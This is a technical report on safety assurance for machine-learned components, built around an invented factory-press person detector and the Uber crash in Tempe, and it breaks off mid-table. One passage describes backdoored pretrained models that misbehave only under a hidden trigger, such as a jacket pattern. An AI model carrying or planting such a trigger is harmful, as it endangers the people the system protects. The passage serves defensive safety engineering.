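# Supervision and controls over the people and processes that shape an AI component

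## How people shape a learned component, and why it needs controls from outside

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. In the most common form of training, people collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the component's outputs mostly match those answers. Image classifiers and the perception software in self-driving cars are built this way.

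A learned component goes through specification, data preparation, training, testing, release, operation, maintenance and retirement. People do the work at every stage, and their work affects how the component behaves. This influence is hard to see afterwards, because a file of weights looks much the same whether the data was labelled carefully or carelessly.

The running example is an invented factory press with a moving arm and a camera above it. A learned component, the detector, takes each camera image and outputs whether a person is inside a zone marked on the floor. If so, a controller stops the press. The hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm, is the arm moving while someone is within reach. The detector's operating domain is the range of conditions it has to work in, including the light level, the camera height, and people standing or crouching, in overalls or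 winter coats. Its stakeholders are anyone who shapes it, depends on it or could be harmed through it. They include the firm that labels the images and the night cleaner, whom nobody thought to photograph.

### Four kinds of influence

An influence is any action, decision, assumption or omission by a person or process that changes what the component does. Engineers who write safety standards usually use the terms systematic faults, human factors and organisational factors instead. A systematic failure results from a mistake in design or process and recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, a wrong formula gives the wrong answer every time, unlike a relay, which wears out at a random moment. Human factors cover what people can and cannot reliably do when they work with a machine, and organisational factors include competence, roles and management. The IET's *The Application of Artificial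 Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution, follows this custom, with one part on systematic errors that come from data and a separate chapter on human factors.

Separate headings for data errors, human-factors problems and organisational problems split up cases that belong under all three, such as a labeller who makes errors by hurrying because the contract pays per image. The term "influence" covers the whole sequence, from the person or process that starts it to the resulting change in the component's behaviour.

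Some influences are plain mistakes. To train an object detector, somebody has to draw a box around each object in each image and label it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies, lists missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels as the ways this goes wrong. If a labeller overlooks a man crouching behind a pallet, the training program treats that picture as another example of empty floor.

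People also shape a component through assumptions that nobody examined, and a reviewer may find no error to point to. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of bears. Every label could have been correct, but the people who gathered the pictures had assumed that only the animals differed. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, gives a medical example in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear regulator. A program meant to find anomalies in X-ray images could instead pick up the hospital name printed on them, if most of the positive cases came from one hospital.

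Pressure and incentives work more slowly. Adelard points out that a company may adopt AI to raise throughput or to employ less skilled and cheaper operators, and those operators may lack the time or knowledge to notice a wrong output. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) adds that firms have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them. In the factory, a detector that stops the press twenty times a shift reduces output, and sooner or later a production manager asks the engineer to make it less sensitive.

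The remaining kind is deliberate tampering. Many teams take a model trained by another organisation and adjust it with their own data, often without knowing where the original code or data came from. The model could therefore contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes it misbehave only under particular circumstances. For example, a detector with a backdoor might work perfectly except when the person in view has a certain pattern on his jacket. Adelard notes that backdoors can be accidental as well as malicious, so it is not always easy to distinguish tampering from a mistake.

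The sorting is still worth doing, because a check that works on one kind can be useless on another. A second labeller will probably catch the overlooked man behind the pallet, but someone who sees the same pictures as the first labeller has no particular reason to ask why there is always snow behind the bears. A saboteur who knows what the second labeller looks for can work around that check.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, argues that an error early in a chain spreads by altering the inputs and decisions on which later stages depend. It cites a self-driving taxi in San Francisco whose perception software misclassified a situation. The planning software then began to pull the car over when it should have stayed where it was, and the car dragged a pedestrian. Errors can spread in a similar way across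 a component's life cycle. Suppose the engineer who specifies the factory detector assumes a camera height of four metres. The photographers collect images from that height, and the training program fits the detector to them. The testers usually draw their test pictures from the same collection, so they find nothing wrong, and the detector may fail when a fitter mounts the camera at three metres.

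### Where the trace from requirement to behaviour breaks

People influence ordinary safety software too, and engineers have a well-tried way to trace that influence. For example, a simple light barrier might be required to cut power to a press within a stated time when something interrupts the beam. Engineers turn this requirement into a design and then into code, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the lines that implement it and back again. Testers concentrate on boundary values, since the behaviour in between is predictable from the code. If someone finds a fault, engineers locate the line, correct it, work out which other parts the change could affect, and test those again.

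The detector's requirement reads something like "detect any person in the zone", and it cannot get much more exact. Adelard argues that if anyone could state the correct output for every possible image, a programmer could probably build the function without AI. The training data therefore becomes the real specification. The National Academies say much the same, and add that a specification made of examples is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the hope that an image lying between two training examples will get an answer between their labels. Adelard doubts this, because the output is often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs", with defects far from any boundary a tester would think to try.

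A reviewer cannot find a group of weights that corresponds to the requirement "detect any person", and an engineer cannot trace a missed person back to the training example or setting responsible. Retraining with more pictures of crouching people to fix a miss changes the detector's behaviour on all images, including those it used to get right, and even the order of the training pictures can affect the result. Configuration control, which means recording every version of data, code, settings and model and allowing changes only through approval, is as feasible here as for other software. It lets a team rebuild exactly the same detector, but not predict how that detector will behave.

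In principle, a fixed detector fails systematically, producing the same wrong output every time it is given the same image. Adelard argues that it is more practical to treat these failures as if they were random, because nobody can say in practice which images will cause them. This is reasonable for one detector but risky when several are used together. Ten identical detectors around one press do not fail independently, because a flaw in their shared training data is a common cause that can make several of them fail at once.

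### The British nuclear approach, and how AI strains it

Nuclear regulators met a milder form of this problem decades ago, when safety systems began to use computers that were too complex for the usual reliability calculations. Their answer is relevant to a factory camera, and regulators are now also working on computer vision. In May, ONR (2026) reported on a seven-month sandbox project in which regulators and industry worked together on AI for computer vision and data classification in nuclear installations.

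ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, sets out the existing approach, which calls for two separate demonstrations. Production excellence means showing that the makers did everything well, from the first specification to the commissioned system. This includes following accepted design standards, using a quality management system, testing every function, and having people who did not design the system verify it. In independent confidence building, a team independent of the suppliers thoroughly examines the finished product and how its makers built and tested it, preferably using different methods. Independence here means separating the checker from the work, whether in people, information, methods or incentives.

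The two demonstrations affect each other. If the outside team finds many faults, ONR treats them as evidence against the production process as well as problems to fix.

Without a robust justification for a better figure, ONR generally limits the reliability claimed for a computer-based system to about 3 failures in every 10 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. With such a justification, the best figure it considers defensible for any single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. In the factory, that would be one missed stop for every 10,000 times a person steps into the zone.

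AI weakens production excellence in two ways. First, good practice for developing learned components is still unsettled, the work is often experimental, and Adelard warns that anything written down may soon be out of date. This might improve with time. The second, deeper problem is that training removes the trace from intention to behaviour. Good practice is valuable because each phase of development uses that trace to catch faults from the phase before, so without it a team could follow an excellent standard exactly and still know little about its detector.

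The same loss weakens independent confidence building. An outside team can still analyse the conventional code that runs the model and prove, for instance, that it will not crash. For the trained weights, it mostly has to rely on black-box testing, feeding in inputs and checking the outputs. Any test set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible camera images. Both demonstrations therefore depend on test results, and if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the second demonstration adds less than it appears to.

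Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot at present achieve the reliability of conventional software, and calls the difficulties "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. Elsewhere in the same work, Adelard makes a different claim, that nobody can *show* the required reliability. A detector might in fact miss fewer than one person in 10,000, but the factory would have no sound way of knowing this, and a safety argument can only use what someone can demonstrate.

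The National Academies reach a similar conclusion about present components, because statistical training discounts rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. They want developers to redesign the component itself so that it holds a verified level of accuracy throughout its operating domain, with training data engineered scenario by scenario. If that succeeds, both demonstrations would become somewhat easier. Until then, a factory that wants to use a detector needs another source of assurance.

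The nuclear principles are under revision. ONR (2026) opened a consultation in July, and the final text is due by the end of the year. The term "programmable safety systems" would replace "computer-based safety systems". ONR's explanation for this change mentions software and programmable logic chips, but not machine learning.

### Justifying the system around the component

Adelard proposes that if nobody can establish enough confidence in the component, the safety case must cover the whole arrangement of people and equipment around it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Adelard calls this arrangement an "AI-modulated system" and avoids the more usual "AI-enabled" because that word presupposes a benefit nobody has yet demonstrated. The system includes work done long before the component was switched on.

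| Part of the model | Main elements | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Overall system | Requirements, outside suppliers, governance, acceptance roles, safety case | The machine builder's specification, the seller of the base model, the manager who accepts the detector into service |
| Design | Human factors work, training data, model design, training, checking roles | Photographers, labellers, the engineer who sets the sensitivity |
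| Running system | Trained model, monitors, sensors, actuators, users, people nearby | Camera, controller, press, operator, night cleaner |
| Wider surroundings | Regulation, policy, ethical frameworks, the public | The workplace safety inspectorate and the standards that apply |

The model is deliberately general. It leaves out the relationships between the elements, which Adelard expects each project to work out for itself, so it helps people decide where to look for hazards but does not identify them. It is useful for the detector because it includes labellers and base-model suppliers alongside the camera and the press. An analysis that began at the camera would miss most of the influences described above.

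Adelard sets out three ways to justify using an AI component within this wider system. One is to show that the system tolerates the component's failures, so that no output can cause a hazard. Engineers usually ensure this by putting hard limits on the output, such as a cap in ordinary software or a valve that physically cannot open past a certain point. A factory could use the detector only to dim the lights over an empty press, where a wrong answer would hurt nobody. Adelard notes that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the factory still has to show that the AI does something useful.

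Another justification is that the component could cause a hazard but something else in the system prevents it. This may be a person or a monitor, which is a separate device or program that watches the component's inputs, internal state or outputs and triggers a safe response. A simple monitor is limited, since one that always produced the right answer would make the AI unnecessary, but it may not need the right answer to prevent the hazard. Suppose carts pass through the outer part of the zone all day, so that only a detector able to tell people from carts is practical there, while nothing should enter the last metre before the arm. A plain light barrier can guard that metre and stop the press when anything crosses it.

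Another argument for using an AI component is that its benefits outweigh its risks. British safety law expects risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard accepts that an AI component may introduce some risk if it removes more, as when automation spares an operator exposure to radiation. If the factory's only protection so far has been a painted line, a detector that misses a few people may well be an improvement. On its own, though, this looks like the weakest justification for a detector that guards people. It requires an estimate of how often the detector fails, which is very hard to establish, and it is difficult to sustain once a conventional device could do the job reliably.

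A real safety case would mix these, hazard by hazard. The factory can tolerate some needless stops, but it needs something else to catch anyone the detector misses, and must then argue that the remaining risk is worth accepting. Here the light barrier is an added mitigation, a measure outside the component that lowers risk when the component cannot be fully trusted. Adelard still asks for some evidence that the component works, because one that is nearly always wrong is not worth installing, however well the rest of the system compensates.

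### Supervision, control and oversight

Laws and standards often ask for "human oversight" of AI without making clear what it means. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight and call the two together "supervision". They define control as operational measures taken before or during use, such as software limits, a shutdown procedure, or a person who must approve each action. Oversight happens after the event or as part of management and governance. It works by detecting failures, correcting them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones.

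The boundary between oversight and control is less firm than the definitions suggest, as the paper acknowledges. It gives the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector provides oversight if the line and the inspector are treated as separate, but is a human in the loop and part of the system's control if they are treated as a single system. The paper regards this choice as a management decision with practical consequences. It also recommends that firms record for each measure which risk it addresses, what the human does, what conditions it depends on and how it can fail, which is more useful than labelling the measure as oversight or control.

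This report keeps their sense of oversight but uses "supervision" more narrowly, to distinguish a person who is watching from a barrier that works when nobody is. Supervision means watching work or a running system with the authority to step in. A control is a rule, limit, approval step or technical barrier that constrains what people or the component can do. For example, a shift leader who watches the press with a stop button in reach is supervising, the lock that prevents a restart without a key is a control, and the monthly review of stops and near misses is oversight. The same terms apply upstream, where many of the influences on the component enter. A senior labeller who checks a trainee's work is supervising, and a rule that two people must approve any change to the training images is a control.

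Oversight depends on the other two more than its prominence in regulation suggests. Manheim and Homewood observe that oversight meant to prevent failures ultimately requires control. A review team may discover before release that the detector misses crouching people, but the press is no safer unless someone has the power to hold back the release.

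## Specification: how assumptions enter, and how hazard analysis finds them

The people who specify a component shape it before there is anything to review or hold back. They decide what it is for, where it has to work and which mistakes matter most, before training data becomes the working specification. A wrong decision can survive every later check, as with the assumed camera height.

### What a specifier decides

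Training needs a target that a program can calculate. The factory's goal is that nobody gets hurt, but a program cannot calculate that from a camera image, so the specifier picks a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal. An obvious proxy is accuracy, the share of cases the detector gets right.

Suppose that in one week people enter the zone 200 times and carts pass through it 5,000 times. The detector scores each image for how likely it is to contain a person, and the controller stops the press when the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, the detector misses 1 person and stops the press for 100 carts. With a higher threshold, it misses 4 people and stops the press for 20 carts. Raising the threshold therefore cuts total errors from 101 to 24 and increases accuracy from 98.1% to 99.5%, but it quadruples the number of missed people.

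Accuracy gives this result because it weights a missed person and a needless stop equally. The specifier could instead state how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one missed person. The low threshold causes 80 extra stops and avoids 3 misses, so it is the better choice if one missed person matters more than about 27 needless stops. Hardly anyone would dispute that for a machine that can kill. Once the specification includes this figure, a production manager who wants fewer stops has to argue for changing it.

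Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly to such totals. The objective function, the quantity that training maximises or minimises, can absorb many dangerous situations without anyone writing them down or deciding how to guard against them. For example, a fitter crouching behind the arm is counted as one more error in the sum.

Regulators can choose bad proxies too. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often the automation disengages and a human takes over. An accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), repeats a criticism of this measure. A developer could improve its figures by making the automation slower to disengage, which might increase the risk, while a cautious developer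 with more safety checks would look worse.

The specifier also defines the operating domain. "Normal factory lighting" may mean the day shift to the person who writes it, while the cleaner works after most of the lamps are off. A limit needs something to enforce it. The NTSB found that software in Uber's test cars blocked self-driving outside mapped routes, but the human operator had to enforce the limits on heavy rain and snow.

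Cases that the specifier leaves out are harder to spot than badly drawn limits, because the reviewer has no text to check. Many omissions come from expecting too much of the AI. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) uses the term "latent functionality gap" for the resulting situation, in which a person unexpectedly has to step in for the AI, perhaps without the time or means to do so. If the factory's specification assumes that the detector handles every posture, nobody will plan for an operator having to notice a kneeling colleague and reach the stop button. The same paper cites research that identified at least ten significant subjective decisions by designers of machine-learning algorithms, and adds that no accepted practice exists for evaluating them.

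### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such problems before they hurt anyone. In traditional methods, they divide a system into parts, work out how each part could fail, and combine the results. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the observation that an accident can happen even when no part has failed.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed, and sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software requirements. Although the sensors and software both worked as built, the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

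In the first of STPA's four steps, the analysts ask the stakeholders which losses they cannot accept, such as injury or lost production. They then name the hazards, which must describe states of the whole system. "Brake failure" and "distracted operator" do not qualify because they are causes, and naming causes this early makes other causes easy to overlook. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must maintain.

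Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom. Controllers with more authority go higher up. Arrows pointing down show control actions, such as commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Each has a process model, which is the information or beliefs about the controlled process that it bases its actions on. At the critical moment, the Mars lander's process model wrongly recorded the spacecraft as being on the ground.

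In the third step, the analysts take each control action and look for ways it could be unsafe. Dobbe, following Leveson, gives four:

- the controller does not give an action that safety requires;
- it gives an action that is unsafe;
- it gives the action at the wrong time;
- it stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that a full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because few actions are always unsafe.

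In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely. Feedback may be missing or late, the process model may be wrong, or the controller may follow a bad rule. They also consider how a correct action might fail to take effect. Each scenario can lead to a new requirement or a new controller, and the analysts then repeat the analysis on the changed design.

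### A small STPA on the factory detector

For the press, the losses are injury (L-1) and lost production (L-2). One hazard is the arm moving while a person is within reach (H-1), and another is the press standing idle with nobody near (H-2). The constraint for H-1 is that the arm must not move while anyone is within reach.

At the bottom of the control structure, the controller stops and starts the arm, using the detector's output as feedback. An engineer above it sets the detection threshold and reads the log of stops. The production manager instructs the engineer and receives production figures for each shift. The table covers one control action by the controller and one by the engineer.

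| How it goes wrong | Controller: stop the arm | Engineer: raise the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No stop while a cleaner kneels beside the arm (H-1) | Needless stops continue (H-2) |
| Given in the wrong context | A stop for a passing cart (H-2) | Raised although people still crouch in the zone and get low scores (H-1) |
| Wrong time | A stop after the person is already within reach (H-1) | Raised before anyone has tested the new value (H-1) |
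| Wrong duration | The stop ends while the person is still there (H-1) | Raised for one rush order and never lowered again (H-1) |

A competent engineer might raise the threshold, although people still crouch in the zone, because of the feedback available. Every needless stop goes into the log and brings a complaint from the production manager, while a missed person who walks away unhurt leaves no record. The engineer therefore sees evidence only that the detector is too sensitive. The production manager has a target for output but none for missed people, and so pushes only for fewer stops.

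This scenario suggests requirements that don't involve retraining. The light barrier guarding the last metre before the arm can supply some of the missing feedback. If something breaks the beam while the detector reports an empty zone, the controller can log a probable miss. The count will be too low, because it leaves out anyone the detector misses further out, but it gives the engineer a reason to hesitate. The factory could also require any new threshold to be tested with crouching people and then approved by someone whose targets do not depend on output. Temporary changes could expire at the end of the shift.

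### Failure analysis of the training pipeline

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from a possible failure to the harm it might cause. Manufacturers often apply it to a production process, step by step. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies this process version to machine learning, treating the training pipeline as a production line. The method covers eleven steps and comes with a template that already lists possible failures and remedies. The table gives one example for each step.

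| Step | Example of a failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data, or the wrong data | Clear definition of the problem, advice from domain experts |
| 2. Collect data | Rare situations are missing | Sampling that includes rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | Import leaves gaps or errors | Automated import |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Automatic checks for outliers and duplicates |
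| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values adds bias | Standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Repeated training and testing on different subsets |
| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does badly on new data | A separate validation set |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure | Several measures, detailed study of errors |
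| 9. Deploy model | Nobody can undo a bad release | A way to return to a known version |
| 10. Validate model | Test data derives from training data | An independent data set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitoring for changes in data and results |

For each failure, the team scores how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies these scores to get a risk priority number, and a named owner must act on failures with high numbers. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of failures that the template does not list.

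Multiplying the scores can produce a misleading ranking. Suppose the factory team scores each factor from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Forgetting to request pictures of crouching people might get 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which makes 180. A fault that often duplicates images might get 4, 8 and 6, which makes 192. The duplicated images then rank above the omission that could kill someone, so a sensible team would also sort the list by severity alone.

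The method is practical and fairly easy to start, and the factory would learn from step 8 not to rely on accuracy. For specification, its weakness is that it begins with data requests, after somebody has already chosen the goal. Step 1 calls for a clear problem definition, which is good advice but doesn't ensure that the team has chosen the right problem. Some of the suggested remedies also don't fit the problems they are meant to fix. For delays in importing data, for example, the paper recommends data-quality checks, which would not make the data arrive sooner. Schmitt and colleagues present the method as one part of a wider safety case and leave a worked demonstration of its benefits to future work.

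### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB investigation gives an unusually complete account of how decisions made months earlier affected the last six seconds before the crash.

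The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle for a while. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it based its prediction of her path on the goal that its designers had assigned to the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane and that an unknown object would stay still, but Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time.

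The designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software might still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but its classification was not stable.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision. ATG had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. ATG said it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system gave no alert at the start of that second. Afterwards, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert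 and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

The two braking limits together also meant that, even without the pause, the car could not have reached its maximum permitted braking before it hit her. Braking that increases at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, which is longer than the time that remained.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but ATG's design switched both off whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With its standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been somewhat worse.

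All this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time, and named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails.

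Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It merged the jobs after installing a tablet that made recording easier, and the merger also let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car. The change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have noticed the hazard or the operator's use of a phone.

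Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so ATG could have checked on its operators. But managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Finding that many with so few checks should have suggested to them that there were more. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In the last quarter of 2017, she had received a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but not on whether she watched the road.

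ATG employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Yet people in the company knew about jaywalkers, the case that the software designers had left out. Operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for jaywalkers, and they told investigators they routinely met real ones. ATG's cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times.

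The NTSB listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

ATG stopped road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018. It changed the radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on braking priorities so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. ATG removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. When ATG simulated the accident with newer software, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided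 the collision.

ATG also went back to having two people in every car, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, and let any employee request a halt to testing. It reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. But by then its cars drove at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened at the old limit of 45 mph.

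### What each method could have found

The table compares the influences at ATG with what each method leads analysts to examine. Hindsight makes it easy to overrate a method, so "yes" means only that one of the method's regular steps leads directly to the problem.

| Influence at ATG | STPA | ML FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks | Yes, as a wrong process model | Possibly, through expert advice in step 1 |
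| Unstable classification of a person with a bicycle | Yes, as misleading feedback, but with little help on why | Yes, in steps 2, 8 and 10 |
| History discarded when the class changed | Yes, as lost feedback | Unlikely, since it is a design rule outside training |
| One-second pause before braking | Yes, as an action given too late | Unlikely |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Yes, as two controllers sharing one brake | No |
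| One operator and few video checks | Yes, if the diagram includes operators and managers | No |
| No safety division or plan | Only if the diagram extends to senior management | No |

STPA covers more of the list, mainly because most of what went wrong was outside the training pipeline. ML FMEA would have been more useful to a team investigating why the software could not recognise a woman with a bicycle. A company developing a similar system has reason to use both.

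Finding these problems might not have been enough, since ATG had chosen several of them knowingly and for reasons that made sense in isolation. The pause reduced false alarms, switching off Volvo's brakes avoided interference, and the tablet simplified the operator's job. A control diagram would have shown that the first two decisions depended on the operator and that the third made that role harder to perform. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* identifies two requirements that Uber's designers missed: alerting the operator when the vision system had trouble identifying a possible threat, and detecting a distracted operator. Both concern feedback, and the fourth step of STPA includes looking for missing feedback.

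### Evidence for STPA, and the analysts' own assumptions

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems: a linear regression model for predicting late-onset sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system, and a text-to-image generator. The main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, even though AI models are opaque and their capabilities uncertain. The analyses could identify hazards that build up from several minor issues, and could connect a harm to the people able to reduce it. The team used its experience to write a guideline for people without training in system safety, and four people tried an early draft.

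In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified version of STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails, using a large language model for much of the listing. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. One unsafe control action was that data scientists might upgrade the app's language model too early because they trusted a new version without checking how it worked with the rest of the app. This resembles the example of the engineer and the threshold, and it suggests that STPA can find influences from developers as well as faults in operation.

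In both cases the researchers did the analysis themselves. Their results show what STPA can produce when willing analysts use it, but not how many real accidents it prevents or whether another team would find the same hazards. Leveson and Thomas go further, reporting that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. This kind of test is persuasive because the analysts cannot rely on hindsight, though the claim comes from the method's developers. A longer list of hazards is weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues' list of 50, for example, includes a lack of personalised recommendations, and they designed new controllers for only three of the hazards.

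A more serious objection is that an analysis meant to expose assumptions depends on the assumptions of the people doing it. The handbook itself calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". Dobbe shows how much this can matter in predictive policing, where a program forecasts crime from past records. Analysts who draw the system's boundary around the program may find only biased outputs to correct. If they also include the police practices that produced the records, they can see that more arrests in over-policed neighbourhoods lead to more data from those neighbourhoods, and so to further bias. In Tempe, analysts who included only the car in the system would have missed the decision to remove the second operator.

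A formal structure for scenarios can leave less to the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes one, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should make omissions within the diagram easier to find, but it cannot add a person who was left out of the diagram, such as a night cleaner. Analysts also still need skill, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

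Hong and colleagues offer another reply: have a language model suggest stakeholders and hazards that the team would not have considered, and have people judge which ones matter. Their model, GPT-4o, covered all 145 losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. Today's models are far more capable, so the suggestions should be better. But a model working from a written description of the factory will still tend to miss whatever the description leaves out.

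The people who work with the system can supply some of that. Dobbe recommends comparing the mental models of designers, operators and those affected, since each group holds different beliefs about how the system behaves. ATG could have done this simply by showing a few test operators the list of pedestrian goals and asking what was missing.

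## Training data: labelling mistakes, poisoned examples and the checks on both

A good hazard analysis lists dangerous situations in the factory, such as a cleaner kneeling beside the arm. The training program does not use that list. It fits the detector to labelled images, so if the specification requires the detector to recognise kneeling people but the labellers leave them unmarked, the detector will learn to ignore them. The program will not register this as an error, because it compares the detector's output only with the labels. Adelard considers such mismatches between requirement and examples likely, and a significant challenge for anyone trying to justify the component.

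Adelard wants the safety case to show that the data is relevant to the intended use, trustworthy, and sufficient to cover the conditions the component will meet. These aims can conflict. Images from the factory's own camera are the most relevant, but hardly any of them will show a kneeling cleaner. A purchased collection may show thousands of kneeling people, but in other buildings and under other cameras. Simulated images are plentiful, but every simulation simplifies, and nobody can reliably predict how a small simplification will affect the trained model. Adelard suggests including more dangerous cases than an ordinary week would produce, and documenting the reasons for each choice of data.

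The National Academies recommend estimating how many images each situation needs by plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes as the training set grows. If the curve is still rising, more images should help. If it has flattened while the detector still makes mistakes, the cause may be a problem that more images will not fix, such as a poor camera or inconsistent labels.

### The route of one image

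Suppose the camera records a cleaner kneeling beside the arm, half behind a pallet, at 5.40 one morning. At least seven people or teams affect whether that image reaches the training set and in what form.

| Who | What they do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter | Mounts and focuses the camera | The pallet hides more of the floor than the specifier expected |
| Production manager | Decides when the factory records | Recording covers only the day shift, so the image never exists |
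| Data engineer | Selects frames and removes near-duplicates | A filter that keeps only frames with movement drops a cleaner who is kneeling still |
| Legal team | Sets privacy rules | Staff delete the image because the cleaner never gave consent |
| Labeller | Checks boxes that a program drew in advance | The program missed the cleaner, and the labeller approves the image as empty |
| Reviewer | Checks a sample of finished labels | The sample leaves this image out |
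| Training engineer | Shrinks the images and divides them into training and test sets | The cleaner's shoulder becomes a few grey pixels |

A wrong label can do more damage than a lost image. If a picture of a kneeling cleaner is missing from the training data, the detector may still learn to recognise the cleaner from similar pictures of people. But if the picture is included and labelled "empty", training pushes the detector towards ignoring the cleaner.

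### How labels go wrong in practice

Carmakers have bought labelled images on a large scale for years, and their suppliers know a lot about how labelling goes wrong. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Johansson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including the UK. The companies ranged from a carmaker to firms that label images or check their quality. The researchers identified 18 recurring types of error, in three classes, from about 50 hours of transcripts of 19 interviews.

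| Class | Types of error | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
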